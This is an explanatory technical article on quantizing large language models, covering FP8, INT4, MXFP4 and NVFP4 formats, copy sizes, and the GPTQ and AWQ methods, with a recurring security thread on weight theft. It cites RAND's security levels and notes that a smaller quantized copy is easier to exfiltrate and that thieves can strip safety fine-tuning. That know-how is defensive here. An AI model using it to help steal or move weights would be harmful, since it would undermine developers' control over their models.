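# Making and Confining Quantized Copies of Frontier AI Models

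## What quantization does, and why the result needs guarding

Quantization means storing the numbers that make up a machine learning model with fewer bits each. Developers mostly apply it to large language models after training, so that the model fits on fewer chips and answers faster. The conversion leaves the original unchanged and produces a second, smaller model that runs on its own. This extra copy is harmless if anyone may already download the model. But if the developer of a frontier model, meaning one that matches or beats the most capable systems of its time, keeps the numbers secret, quantization creates another copy of the developer's most valuable asset, and its smaller size makes it easier to steal.

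A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learns in training, and a large model has many billions of them. They are arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a grid of weights and passes the result to the next layer. These intermediate results are called activations, and unlike the weights, they change with every input. Inference means running the finished model on an input to get an output, which a language model produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them, although the hardware still has to store them all.

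Red Hat, a software company, explains in its *LLM quantization guide* (2026) that a typical block of a language model has seven linear layers, four in the attention section and three in the feed-forward network that follows. Developers quantize these layers because they contain nearly all the parameters and account for nearly all the computation. They usually leave the model's first and last layers alone, because these contain few of the parameters and rounding them reduces accuracy.

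### Four weights, rounded

Developers usually release weights in BF16, a format with 16 bits per number. Four bits allow only sixteen patterns, so a 4-bit version has to replace every weight with one of at most sixteen values. The simplest method fits a small, evenly spaced grid of values over a group of weights.

The weights 0.62, −0.45, 0.08 and −1.40 can be quantized to whole numbers from −7 to 7. Dividing the largest magnitude, 1.40, by 7 gives the scale, s = 0.20, which is the difference between the weights that neighbouring integers represent. The computer stores each weight w as the integer q = round(w / s), and at inference it uses s × q in place of w.

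| Original weight | Divided by 0.20 | Stored integer | Recovered weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 3.10 | 3 | 0.60 | −0.02 |
| −0.45 | −2.25 | −2 | −0.40 | +0.05 |
| 0.08 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| −1.40 | −7.00 | −7 | −1.40 | 0.00 |

No error can exceed half the scale, here 0.10. The weight with the largest magnitude, −1.40, comes back exactly because it set the scale, while the smallest rounds to zero. The smallest is lost because −1.40 is an outlier, which makes the grid coarser for every weight that shares its scale. Without it, the largest magnitude would be 0.62, the scale would shrink to about 0.089, and the other three weights would all come back to within 0.01.

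Quantization only halves the storage in this toy case. The four original weights take 64 bits at 16 bits each. The four 4-bit integers take 16 bits, and the 16-bit scale brings the total to 32. Practical formats use each scale for a larger group of weights, which makes the overhead small.

The layer's output matters more than any single weight. Suppose the activations arriving at these four weights are 1, 2, 0.5 and 1. The original weights give a sum of −1.64 and the recovered ones give −1.60. The activation of 2 doubled the effect of the second weight's error, and errors of opposite sign partly cancelled. Rounding each weight to its nearest grid point therefore does not necessarily give the most accurate output. According to Red Hat, naive rounding does hurt a model, and the methods that work first run a small sample of text, called calibration data, through the model to find out which weights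 matter most.

Post-training quantization (PTQ) rounds the weights of a finished model without retraining it. Quantization-aware training (QAT) trains the model with the rounding applied, so the weights adapt to it. The subject here is PTQ, which turns the source weights, usually in BF16, into a quantized copy.

### Why developers do it

The most obvious reason to quantize a model is to save memory. Red Hat gives the example of Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta with 109 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take about 220 GB and need three graphics processors (GPUs) with 80 GB of memory each. At one byte they fit on two GPUs, and at half a byte they take about 55 GB and fit on one. A server also needs memory for the requests it is handling, but shrinking the weights still clearly reduces the hardware cost.

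Quantization also makes the model faster. To generate a token, the chip has to fetch the weights from its main memory into the small, fast memory beside its processing units, which takes longer than the multiplication. Storing each weight in half as many bits halves the amount of data the chip has to fetch. When the model reads a long prompt, multiplication is the bottleneck, so a developer gains by quantizing the activations as well, since recent chips do more low-precision operations per second.

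Red Hat measured both effects together on Llama 3 70B, running on two Nvidia H100 GPUs with prompts of about 1,024 tokens and answers of about 128. Going from 16 to 8 bits for weights and activations raised throughput from 158 to 474 input tokens per second and cut the wait for the first token under load from over 30 seconds to about 4.8. This is one workload on one older model, tested by a company that sells software for serving quantized models, so the threefold gain may not carry over to other deployments. Still, quantization clearly makes serving faster, and Red Hat claims that almost every language model now in production is quantized.

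### What a thief gets

Red Hat's examples are open models. RAND, a non-profit research organisation, excluded such models from its study *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), reasoning that there is no value in securing any particular copy of a model once it is public. The study focuses on weights that developers keep private.

RAND argues for guarding weights above all else because a thief who has them needs little more to run the model. The weights condense the data, algorithms and computing that went into training, and RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Without the weights, someone would have to pay for all of that again to reproduce the model. A thief who has them still needs computing power for inference, which RAND put in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief also needs the model's architecture,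 the plan of how its layers fit together, but might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

Once an attacker has the weights, abusing the model "without restrictions or monitoring is eminently feasible", according to RAND. A developer that offers a model over the internet can close accounts, screen requests and keep logs, but these defences run on its own servers and don't cover a stolen copy. The copy is still trained to refuse dangerous requests, but this gives little protection. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, pointed out that whoever steals the weights can remove the safety fine-tuning, and that the developer loses all control over who uses the model and for what. The developer can't recall the weights either. RAND knew of at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

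A quantized copy is smaller than the original but carries the same risk. RAND notes that 4-bit versions of models perform decently, so it advises defenders to assume 4-bit weights when calculating how much data a thief would have to move. It adds that even part of a mixture-of-experts model's weights, perhaps a quarter, might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities.

### Five levels of protection

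RAND grades the protection of model weights by the attackers it is likely to stop, on a scale from security level 1 (SL1) to SL5. Each level corresponds to one class of attack operation, which RAND describes by the people, time and money involved. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up, reprints the definitions unchanged.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough upper size of the operation |
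|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including untargeted mass attacks | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy opportunity | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with far fewer resources but real access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with varied skills, a year, $10 million, plus the resources of a state |
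| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion |

SL4 is therefore the first level aimed at states. It should stop many of the leading state-sponsored hacking groups and many foreign intelligence agencies, which can draw on legal cover and intercepted communications as well as their own software. SL4 covers their routine operations, and RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 of these a year. SL5 covers the few operations that such a nation prioritizes above all others. RAND sets a weaker standard there, defining an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them.

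The grades are expert judgements. The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 measures would hold against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND says that its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A developer that claims to be "at SL4" is therefore saying which precautions it has in place, without establishing how well they would withstand an attack.

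There is little public information about which security levels companies have reached. Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group working on the highest level, guessed in May 2025 that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on parts of SL4. She said that nobody states this publicly and that the estimate was her own, and it is now well over a year old. RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024.

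### Access without possession

From SL3 upward, RAND's main defence against insiders is to let people work on the weights only through a narrow, logged interface that never hands over the weights. Even an authorised researcher gets no direct read access to any copy, because anyone who can read the file can easily copy it. The simplest interface of this kind is the one customers already use, which takes in text and returns tokens. RAND thinks the approach is practical because most uses of a model do not require flexible access to the full weights, though it concedes that much popular software for debugging and studying a model's internals assumes such access.

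*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, describes a stricter version. It keeps the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated systems inside a network with no outside connection. Only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed may run in an enclave, and nobody may write code there interactively. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth is meant to prevent theft of the weights even if the other defences fail.

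A limit on output suits some ordinary tasks well. Suppose an engineer tests a model on a thousand exam questions. The job uses the weights heavily, but the engineer needs only a few metrics back, such as a score, an error rate, and an average response time. Four such numbers at 32 bits each take up 16 bytes. The security team could cap output at a kilobyte per run without inconveniencing anyone, and it would then take 55 million runs to copy out the 4-bit Scout, which is 55 GB.

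When the same engineer quantizes the model, the job must read every weight it converts, and its proper output is the 55 GB of quantized weights. Neither capping the output's size nor inspecting its contents can distinguish an honest run from a theft, because the honest run produces exactly what a thief would want. RAND's reasoning about theft also relies partly on frontier weights being so large that unauthorised copying is easier to notice and prevent, and quantization deliberately shrinks them.

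Ordinary engineering practice makes quantization harder to secure. Red Hat's quantization tool, LLM Compressor, is an open-source library, and such tools generally include other people's code. RAND asks that any code with access to the weights contain as little outside code as possible. Engineers also like to try a setting, look at the damage layer by layer and try another, which is the interactive work that the 2026 draft forbids inside an enclave. Each trial may also leave a complete model on a disk. RAND lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways attackers bypass a security system altogether, and warns that one such copy can undo otherwise comprehensive protection.

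If the size and content of the output cannot serve as the test, the test has to be where the output goes. The quantized copy can stay inside the protected boundary, the set of machines where readable weights are allowed to exist, while the engineer outside receives only the metrics that show whether the conversion worked. This makes the job much more like the exam-question case, but the conversion, testing and storage must all be built to work without anyone handling the file.

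The work starts with choosing the number format, which sets the size of the copy. The next steps are fitting the rounding to data, testing what the copy has kept and lost, and asking how much further the weights could shrink. After that, the work covers how the smaller size affects transfer, storage and hardware, how to confine the quantization job, and how to record, protect and delete the copies it leaves behind.

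## Choosing the number format and the size of the copy

A number format sets how many bits each weight takes up and which values those bits can represent. The formats in common use in 2026 take eight or four bits per weight. The size of the quantized copy also depends on how many weights share a scale and which layers stay in 16 bits.

### Eight-bit formats

INT8 works like the integer grid in the four-weight example, with values from −127 to 127 instead of −7 to 7. Neighbouring values are as far apart near zero as at the ends of the range.

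Floating-point formats have more of their values near zero. They divide the bits into a sign, an exponent and a mantissa. The exponent selects a power of two, and the mantissa selects a point between that power and the next. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MixFP4*, define the magnitude of a floating-point number as

magnitude = 2^(E − B) × (1 + M / 2^m), where B = 2^(e − 1) − 1.

Here e and m are the numbers of exponent and mantissa bits, and E and M are the whole numbers those bits encode. When E is 0, the magnitude is instead 2^(1 − B) × M / 2^m, so the format can represent zero and a few very small values.

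FP8 comes in two layouts. E4M3 has one sign bit, four exponent bits and three mantissa bits. Its largest value is 448, and it has eight values per doubling. E5M2 has five exponent bits and two mantissa bits, so it reaches 57,344 but has only four values per doubling. Rounding changes a number by at most about 6% in E4M3 and 11% in E5M2, except very close to zero. E4M3 is the usual choice for weights, which rarely need the wider range because a scale can bring them within the narrower one.

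Whether INT8 or FP8 is more accurate depends on the outliers. In the earlier example, the largest weight was −1.40, and INT8 recovered the weight of 0.62 as 0.617, while E4M3 recovered it as 0.600. If the largest weight were −140, the INT8 scale would rise to 1.10, so 0.62 would become 1.10, and −0.45 and 0.08 would both become zero. E4M3 would still return 0.625, −0.469 and 0.078, because its values are closer together near zero.

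### Four-bit formats

Four-bit formats give each small group of weights its own scale, because with so few values available the scale has to fit the weights closely. The simplest format, INT4, stores each weight as an integer from −7 to 7. Commonly, each group of 128 weights shares one 16-bit scale, which adds 16/128 of a bit per weight, for a total of 4.125 bits per weight.

MXFP4 is part of the Microscaling standard of the Open Compute Project, an industry body for data-centre hardware. Each weight has one sign bit, two exponent bits and one mantissa bit (E2M1), so its magnitude before scaling is 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. Every 32 weights share an 8-bit scale, which has only exponent bits (E8M0) and so is always a power of two. Storage therefore averages 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits per weight.

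NVFP4, from the chip designer NVIDIA, has the same eight magnitudes but a scale for every 16 weights. The scale is an E4M3 number, so it can take values between the powers of two. Each weight takes 4 + 8/16 = 4.5 bits, including its share of the scale. Because an E4M3 scale has a limited range, NVFP4 adds a second scale for the whole tensor (one complete grid of weights). The converter sets this second scale by dividing the tensor's largest magnitude by 6 × 448 = 2,688. Zou and colleagues describe the tensor scale as a 32-bit number, while *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (Frumkin, Khodamoradi and colleagues, 2026), a study from the chipmaker AMD, uses 16 bits. Either size adds a negligible amount of storage per weight when millions of weights share the scale.

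The table converts the four weights from the earlier example to each format, treating them as a complete block and leaving out NVFP4's tensor scale.

| Original weight | INT4, scale 0.20 | MXFP4, scale 0.25 | NVFP4, scale 0.234 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| −0.45 | −0.40 | −0.50 | −0.47 |
| 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.125 | 0.12 |
| −1.40 | −1.40 | −1.50 | −1.41 |

Both floating-point formats keep the smallest weight from rounding to zero, though with an error of about half its size. MXFP4 stores the largest weight with an error of 0.10 because its scale must be a power of two. The ideal scale would be 1.40/6 = 0.233, and the nearest power of two is 0.25. NVFP4 can store a scale within half a per cent of the ideal, but it uses a quarter of a bit more per weight.

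Two engineers can convert the same model to MXFP4 and get different files, because a power-of-two scale can be rounded in different ways. Under the usual rule, as Frumkin and colleagues describe it, the converter sets the scale by rounding the block's largest magnitude down to a power of two and dividing by 4. The largest weight, divided by that scale, is then between 4 and 8, but the grid ends at 6. If the largest weight above were −1.90, it would be scaled to −7.6, clipped to −6 and restored as −1.50. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs*, divide the largest magnitude by 6 and round up instead. Their rule gives a scale of 0.5 and restores the same weight as −2.00, but it makes the grid twice as coarse for the other weights. Frumkin and colleagues propose a compromise called Midmax, which keeps the smaller scale unless the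 largest weight would be scaled to 7 or more. It was more accurate than rounding down in 67% of the configurations they tested with four-bit weights and activations.

The hardware often limits the choice of format. Red Hat notes that NVIDIA's Hopper chips have dedicated FP8 circuits, while the older Ampere chips rely on INT8. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips and AMD's latest accelerators calculate directly in FP4. Zhang and colleagues cite peak speeds for a 72-chip Blackwell system that double from BF16 to FP8 and again from FP8 to FP4. A chip without FP4 circuits can still store weights in four bits and convert them before each calculation, which saves memory but does not speed up the arithmetic.

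### The size of a trillion-parameter model

If each weight takes b bits and each group of g weights shares a scale of s bits, the format uses b + s/g bits per parameter. Multiplying by the number of parameters and dividing by eight gives the size in bytes. The last column assumes that 3% of the parameters stay in BF16, which is typical for the sensitive layers.

| Format | Weights sharing a scale | Bits per parameter | Size of one trillion parameters | Size with 3% in BF16 |
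|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | no scale | 16 | 2,000 GB | 2,000 GB |
| FP8 (E4M3 or E5M2), 32-bit scale | 128 | 8.25 | 1,031 GB | 1,060 GB |
| FP8 or INT8, one scale per tensor | millions | 8.00 | 1,000 GB | 1,030 GB |
| NVFP4 | 16 | 4.5 | 562.5 GB | 606 GB |
| MXFP4 | 32 | 4.25 | 531 GB | 575 GB |
| INT4, 16-bit scale | 128 | 4.125 | 516 GB | 560 GB |

The NVFP4 copy with 3% of its parameters in BF16 averages 0.97 × 4.5 + 0.03 × 16 = 4.845 bits per parameter. This makes it 3.3 times smaller than the BF16 original, not four times smaller as the step from 16 bits to 4 would suggest. Keeping 3% of the parameters in BF16 adds about 43 GB, which is more than the 31 GB difference between NVFP4 and MXFP4. To predict a copy's size, an engineer therefore needs to know which layers are left unquantized as well as the format.

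OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives enough detail to check this method against real files. Both are open mixture-of-experts models with expert weights in MXFP4, and NVIDIA's catalogue entry *gpt oss 120b* lists the rest of the larger model as BF16. That model has 114.71 billion parameters in its expert layers and 2.12 billion elsewhere. At 4.25 and 16 bits per parameter, these should take 60.94 and 4.24 GB, or 65.2 GB in total. OpenAI reports 60.8 GiB, which is 65.3 GB, since a GiB is about 7% larger than a GB.

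The smaller model has 20.9 billion parameters, 8.6% of them outside the expert layers. It averages 5.3 bits per parameter, so it is only 3.0 times smaller than it would be in BF16, compared with 3.6 times for the larger model. The largest mixture-of-experts models shrink the most because experts make up nearly all of their weights.

Activation precision does not affect these sizes, because the file does not contain activations. Engineers write the weight and activation precisions together, so W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations. A W4A16 copy and a W4A4 copy can be the same size and equally easy to move, although they run at different speeds.

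### Converting a model to FP8

FP8 is the simplest conversion to carry out. For each weight matrix, the program takes these steps:

1. Read the BF16 weights and find the largest magnitude among those that will share a scale.
2. Divide that magnitude by 448, the largest E4M3 value, to get the scale.
3. Divide each weight by the scale and round the result to the nearest E4M3 value.
4. Write one byte per weight to the new file, together with the scales.

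For the four example weights, the scale is 1.40/448 = 0.003125. Dividing the weights by it gives 198.4, −144, 25.6 and −448, which round to 192, −144, 26 and −448. Multiplying these by the scale gives 0.600, −0.450, 0.081 and −1.400. The program copies the excluded layers unchanged and adds a description of the format so that the serving software can read the file.

The engineer chooses how many weights share each scale. Using one scale for the whole tensor is simplest, but a single outlier then affects every weight. Using one scale per channel, the row of weights that produces one output, limits the damage to that row. A block scale covers a small tile. The Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI, whose report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two open mixture-of-experts models, uses tiles of 128 by 128 weights for FP8. At that tile size, even a 32-bit scale adds only 0.002 bits per parameter, so scales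 this fine barely affect the size of an FP8 copy.

These steps use only the weights, so weight-only FP8 (W8A16) requires no calibration data. *Who Says Elephants Can't Run* (2022) also avoided calibration with integer formats, by converting only the expert weights of mixture-of-experts models to eight or four bits and leaving the activations in 16 bits. A weight-only converter never has to run the model and can work on one matrix at a time. This suits a confined job, which then needs no sample inputs from outside and never has to hold the whole model in memory.

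Red Hat calls W8A8, which uses eight bits for both weights and activations, the production default on Hopper and newer chips. W8A8 requires scales for the activations as well as the weights. With dynamic scaling, the server computes a fresh scale from the activations for each input, which again needs no calibration data. Static scaling saves work during serving by fixing the scales in advance, but the converter must first run calibration data through the model and record how large the activations get. If an unusual input later produces activations outside the recorded range, the server clips them.

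Published four-bit models have been made both with and without calibration data. NVIDIA (2026) converted the weights and activations of a DeepSeek-V4-Pro release to NVFP4, and lists news articles and multi-turn conversations as its calibration data. *Kimi K2.6 MXFP4*, a user's conversion of another open model, uses plain rounding for the weights and dynamic scales for the activations. GPTQ and AWQ also use calibration data to improve the rounding of the weights.

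### Dealing with outliers

Activations are harder to quantize than weights because they contain more erratic outliers. For each block of 16 values, Zou and colleagues divided the largest magnitude by the block's root-mean-square, a kind of average size. In two eight-billion-parameter models, this ratio was fairly steady across the weight matrices but varied widely across the activations. They also calculated that evenly spaced integers are more accurate than NVFP4's values when the ratio is below 2.224 and less accurate above it, so no four-bit grid is best for every block.

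The most direct remedy is to keep the channels that contain outliers in higher precision, as an earlier method called LLM.int8() does. SmoothQuant instead makes the activations easier to quantize by making the weights harder to quantize. For any factor s, (x / s) × (s × w) equals x × w, so a converter can shrink an activation channel and enlarge the corresponding weights by the same factor without changing the layer's output. Suppose an activation of 40 is multiplied by a weight of 0.05 and contributes 2 to a sum. With s = 20, the activation becomes 2, the weight becomes 1, and the contribution is still 2. The activation no longer forces a coarse grid on its neighbours, but the larger weight may now do so. The factor has to balance these two effects, and the converter needs calibration data to identify which channels have large activations.

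Rotation spreads an outlier across several channels. The converter multiplies the activations by a Hadamard matrix, a grid whose entries are all +1 or −1 divided by the square root of its width. With a width of four, the activations 10, 1, −1 and 0 become

- (10 + 1 − 1 + 0) / 2 = 5
- (10 − 1 − 1 − 0) / 2 = 4
- (10 + 1 + 1 − 0) / 2 = 6
- (10 − 1 + 1 + 0) / 2 = 5.

The largest value falls from 10 to 6, so the scale can be 40% smaller. If X is the activations, W the weights and R the Hadamard matrix, then XR(WR)ᵀ = XWᵀ, so applying the same rotation to the weights keeps the layer's output the same before rounding. A fixed Hadamard matrix requires no calibration data, but the server may have to rotate activations as it runs, which takes some extra computation.

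Frumkin and colleagues tested rotations on six models with one to eight billion parameters, using four bits for both weights and activations. On average, rotation clearly helped MXFP4 but not NVFP4, whose smaller blocks already separate an outlier from most other values. Rotating 16 or 32 channels at a time worked better than rotating all of them together. With suitable techniques, neither format did better on every model. The models were far smaller than frontier models and none was a mixture of experts, so the best combination of format and technique may differ for a frontier model, and several are worth testing.

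### Smaller than what?

The 3.3-fold reduction assumes that the source weights are in BF16. Several of the largest open models no longer come in BF16 because their developers finish training them with four-bit weights. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about new models, recorded the sizes of several such files on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. His *DeepSeek V4* (2026) covers the two DeepSeek models, and his *Kimi K2 Thinking* compares two from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Dividing each file's size by the model's number of parameters shows how compact the file already is.

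| Model | Parameters | Published size | Average bits per parameter | Size if all in BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 65 GB | 4.5 | 234 GB |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 1,030 GB | 8.2 | 2,000 GB |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | 594 GB | 4.8 | 2,000 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 160 GB | 4.5 | 568 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 865 GB | 4.3 | 3,200 GB |

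According to *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek used quantization-aware training on its expert weights instead of shrinking them in a separate job at the end. It did this during post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on raw text into a useful assistant. The training software keeps a 32-bit (FP32) master copy of each expert weight. At each step it rounds the weights to MXFP4, converts the result to FP8, and computes with that. It then applies the corrections to the FP32 copy as if no rounding had taken place.

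Converting DeepSeek's weights from FP4 to FP8 loses no information. E4M3 has enough mantissa bits for every E2M1 value, and its two extra exponent bits can cover differences between the scales of neighbouring MXFP4 blocks, as long as the scales within a 128 by 128 tile do not differ too much. DeepSeek confirmed that its weights meet this condition, so it can train on its existing FP8 software and still produce weights that fit exactly into four bits.

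DeepSeek's models therefore exist in a large and a small form during training. An FP32 master copy of 1.6 trillion parameters would take 6,400 GB, more than seven times the size of the published file. In reinforcement learning, where the model generates answers and learns from their scores, DeepSeek generates the answers with the real FP4 weights so that the model behaves as it will when deployed. The machines doing this work already hold the compact copy, which a security review would miss if it covered only a final quantization job.

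OpenAI and Moonshot have both used 4-bit weights during training. OpenAI post-trained both gpt-oss models with their expert weights in MXFP4, according to the model card. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking* describes quantization-aware training with INT4 expert weights, which Moonshot adopted because models that reason at length often lose a lot of accuracy when quantized after training. Moonshot calls the result lossless but reports every benchmark at INT4, with no higher-precision results for comparison. For Kimi K3, a later model with 2.8 trillion parameters, Kimi (2026) reports using MXFP4 weights from supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) onward. At 4.25 bits each, that many weights would take about 1,490 GB, compared with 5,600 GB in BF16.

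A model released in four bits can have an earlier version that takes up more storage. A copy of DeepSeek's model card hosted by FriendliAI lists the base versions of both V4 models, from before post-training, as mainly FP8 and the finished versions as a mixture of FP4 and FP8. Kimi K2 takes up 1,030 GB, which suggests that it also uses about one byte per parameter. Moving to INT4 therefore made the next model 1.7 times smaller, about half the reduction expected from a BF16 baseline.

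Training a model in FP4 from the start is less established. *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware* (2026) tested it on Llama 3.1-8B. Using MXFP4 only for the forward pass, which produces the model's predictions, required 8–9% more training text than FP8 to reach the same quality. Also using it for the two backward calculations, which determine how to correct the weights, increased this to 26–27%, although a fixed Hadamard rotation brought training back close to FP8. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) simulated the format on chips without FP4 circuits and reported no gain in speed. Training in four bits may still leave a more precise copy of the model. Zou and colleagues, for example, kept the master weights in FP32 in their own four-bit training tests.

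If a model's experts are already in four bits, converting them again mostly changes which hardware can run the model efficiently. NVIDIA's NVFP4 version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an example. NVIDIA made it from the August 2026 release, which *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* (Willison, 2026) lists at 893 GB. NVIDIA gives the parameter count as 1.65 trillion, so the release uses 4.3 bits per parameter. NVFP4's scales take a quarter of a bit more per weight than MXFP4's, so converting the experts should make the copy roughly 50 GB larger. But the copy runs in Blackwell's own format, with four-bit activations as well as weights.

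A size reduction can also be misleading when it is measured from an unpacked file. Moonshot points out that users can unpack Kimi K2 Thinking's INT4 weights into BF16. The resulting file is about 2,000 GB but no more precise, because each weight still has one of the few values that INT4 allowed. Quantizing that file back to four bits would make it more than three times smaller, but only return it to roughly its published size.

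Developers of open models have to disclose the format because nobody could run the files without it, but customers of a closed model receive only tokens. Red Hat's claim that developers quantize almost every model in production includes no names of closed models, and OpenAI's gpt-oss card covers only its open ones. Neither source establishes the precision at which any particular company serves a closed model. Even the published gpt-oss weights don't fully show how OpenAI made them. Zhang and colleagues mention rumours that OpenAI trained the larger model in FP4 but say that no public documentation describes its training configuration.

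An outsider who knows only that a closed model has a trillion parameters therefore cannot tell, as the developer can, whether an NVFP4 copy would be a third the size of the model in service or about the same size. A request to quantize the model should state the format and size of both the source weights and the copy, so that the reviewer can see whether the job creates a smaller target.

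## Fitting the rounding to data with GPTQ and AWQ

A format fixes the values that a weight can take, but the converter must still choose one for each weight. Plain rounding picks the nearest value, while calibrated methods pick values that keep each layer's output on the calibration data close to the original. The two standard methods for four-bit weights are GPTQ, from 2022, and AWQ, from 2023. Red Hat still recommended both in September 2026. GPTQ rounds one column of weights at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to make up for the error. AWQ rescales the weights before rounding so that the most important ones lose less precision. Neither method adds bits, so a calibrated copy is as small and as easy to move as a plainly rounded one.

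### GPTQ

A linear layer multiplies a grid of weights W by its inputs X. W has a row for each output and a column for each input, while X has a column of activations for each calibration token. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, look for the rounded weights Q that minimise

‖WX − QX‖²,

the squared difference between the outputs of the original layer and the rounded one, added up over all the tokens. Each row of W contributes to this sum separately. If δ is the list of rounding errors in one row (original minus rounded), the row's error depends on the activations only through the matrix

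H = 2XXᵀ.

H, the Hessian, has a row and a column for every input. Its diagonal entries are large for inputs with large activations, and its off-diagonal entries are large for pairs of inputs that tend to be large together. The product δᵀHδ is twice the row's squared output error, so minimising it also minimises that error.

GPTQ uses the off-diagonal entries. If two inputs usually rise and fall together, making the weight on one too small does little harm as long as the weight on the other is too large.

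Take a layer with two inputs and a calibration text of two tokens, whose activations are (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.866). These give H = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. The weights are 1.4 and 0.4, and the grid consists of whole numbers. Plain rounding gives (1, 0), which leaves both weights 0.4 too small. The error δᵀHδ is

2 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.96.

GPTQ also rounds the first weight to 1, but it then adjusts the second weight before rounding it. If the second weight moves from 0.4 to 0.4 + t, the error is 0.32 − 0.8t + 2t², which is smallest at t = 0.2. The weight therefore moves to 0.6 and rounds to 1. The result is (1, 1), with errors of 0.4 and −0.6, and

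2 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6² − 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.56.

The second weight is now further from its original value than after plain rounding, but the layer as a whole is more accurate. The output error on the first token falls from 0.6 to 0.1, and the error on the second grows from 0.35 to 0.52.

A real layer has thousands of weights left to adjust after each rounding, and the inverse of H gives the best adjustment for all of them at once. If the weight in column j has a rounding error of e, every remaining weight k in the same row changes by

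−e × (H⁻¹)ₖⱼ / (H⁻¹)ⱼⱼ.

In the example, H⁻¹ is [[2/3, −1/3], [−1/3, 2/3]], so the second weight changes by −0.4 × (−1/3) / (2/3) = 0.2, as before. For a whole matrix, the converter takes these steps:

1. Run the calibration text as far as this layer and add each token's contribution to H.
2. Add a small constant to the diagonal of H and invert the result.
3. Round the first column of weights, in every row, to the grid.
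4. Use H⁻¹ to correct all the columns that are still unrounded.
5. Round the next column, starting from its corrected values, and carry on to the last.

The formula came from an earlier method, Optimal Brain Quantization, which was far too slow for language models. At each step, it rounded the weight in a row that would add the least error, so every row had its own order and needed its own sequence of inverses. Frantar and colleagues found that a fixed order works nearly as well in large layers. (In the example, starting with the second weight would give (2, 0), which also has an error of 0.56.) GPTQ therefore rounds the same column in all rows together and shares one inverse between them, which cuts the arithmetic by a factor of up to 8,192 for a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns.

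Three further changes make the method practical on large models. The first is to update the matrix in blocks. If GPTQ corrected the whole matrix after every column, the chip would do only a few operations on each weight it fetched and would spend much of its time waiting for memory. GPTQ instead works through 128 columns at a time. After each column it corrects only the remaining columns in that block, and it updates the rest of the matrix when the block is finished. The amount of arithmetic is the same, but very large models convert about ten times faster.

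Damping, the small constant in step 2, keeps H invertible when some inputs carry almost no information. GPTQ sets it to 1% of the average diagonal entry. In the example, this adds 0.02 to each one, and the second weight moves to 0.598 instead of 0.6.

Damping alone was not enough for large models. After rounding each column, the converter needs the inverse for the remaining columns, and repeatedly updating H⁻¹ accumulates numerical errors. Eventually the matrix can stop being a valid inverse, and the corrections then push weights in the wrong direction. Frantar and colleagues found that this almost certainly happens in at least a few layers of any model above a few billion parameters. They avoid it with a Cholesky decomposition, a stable standard routine that writes H⁻¹ as UᵀU, where U has only zeros below its diagonal. Row j of U contains everything needed to correct the weights after column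 j, so the converter computes U once instead of repeatedly updating the inverse. For the example, U is [[0.816, −0.408], [0, 0.707]]. Dividing the error of 0.4 by 0.816 gives 0.490, and subtracting 0.490 × (−0.408) from 0.4 gives 0.6, as before.

GPTQ rounds the model one Transformer block (a set of attention and feed-forward layers) at a time, from first to last. After rounding a block, it passes the calibration text through the rounded version to produce the next block's inputs. Each H therefore describes the activations that the layer will receive in the finished copy. This noticeably improved accuracy with almost no extra computation. The method works with nearly any grid, including the four-bit floating-point formats that appeared later.

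### AWQ

*AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that a few weights matter far more than the rest. Rounding OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, to three bits raised its perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Keeping the 1% of weight channels with the largest activations in 16 bits lowered perplexity to 11.39. Keeping the 1% with the largest weights instead only lowered it to 22.37, and keeping a random 1% did not help.

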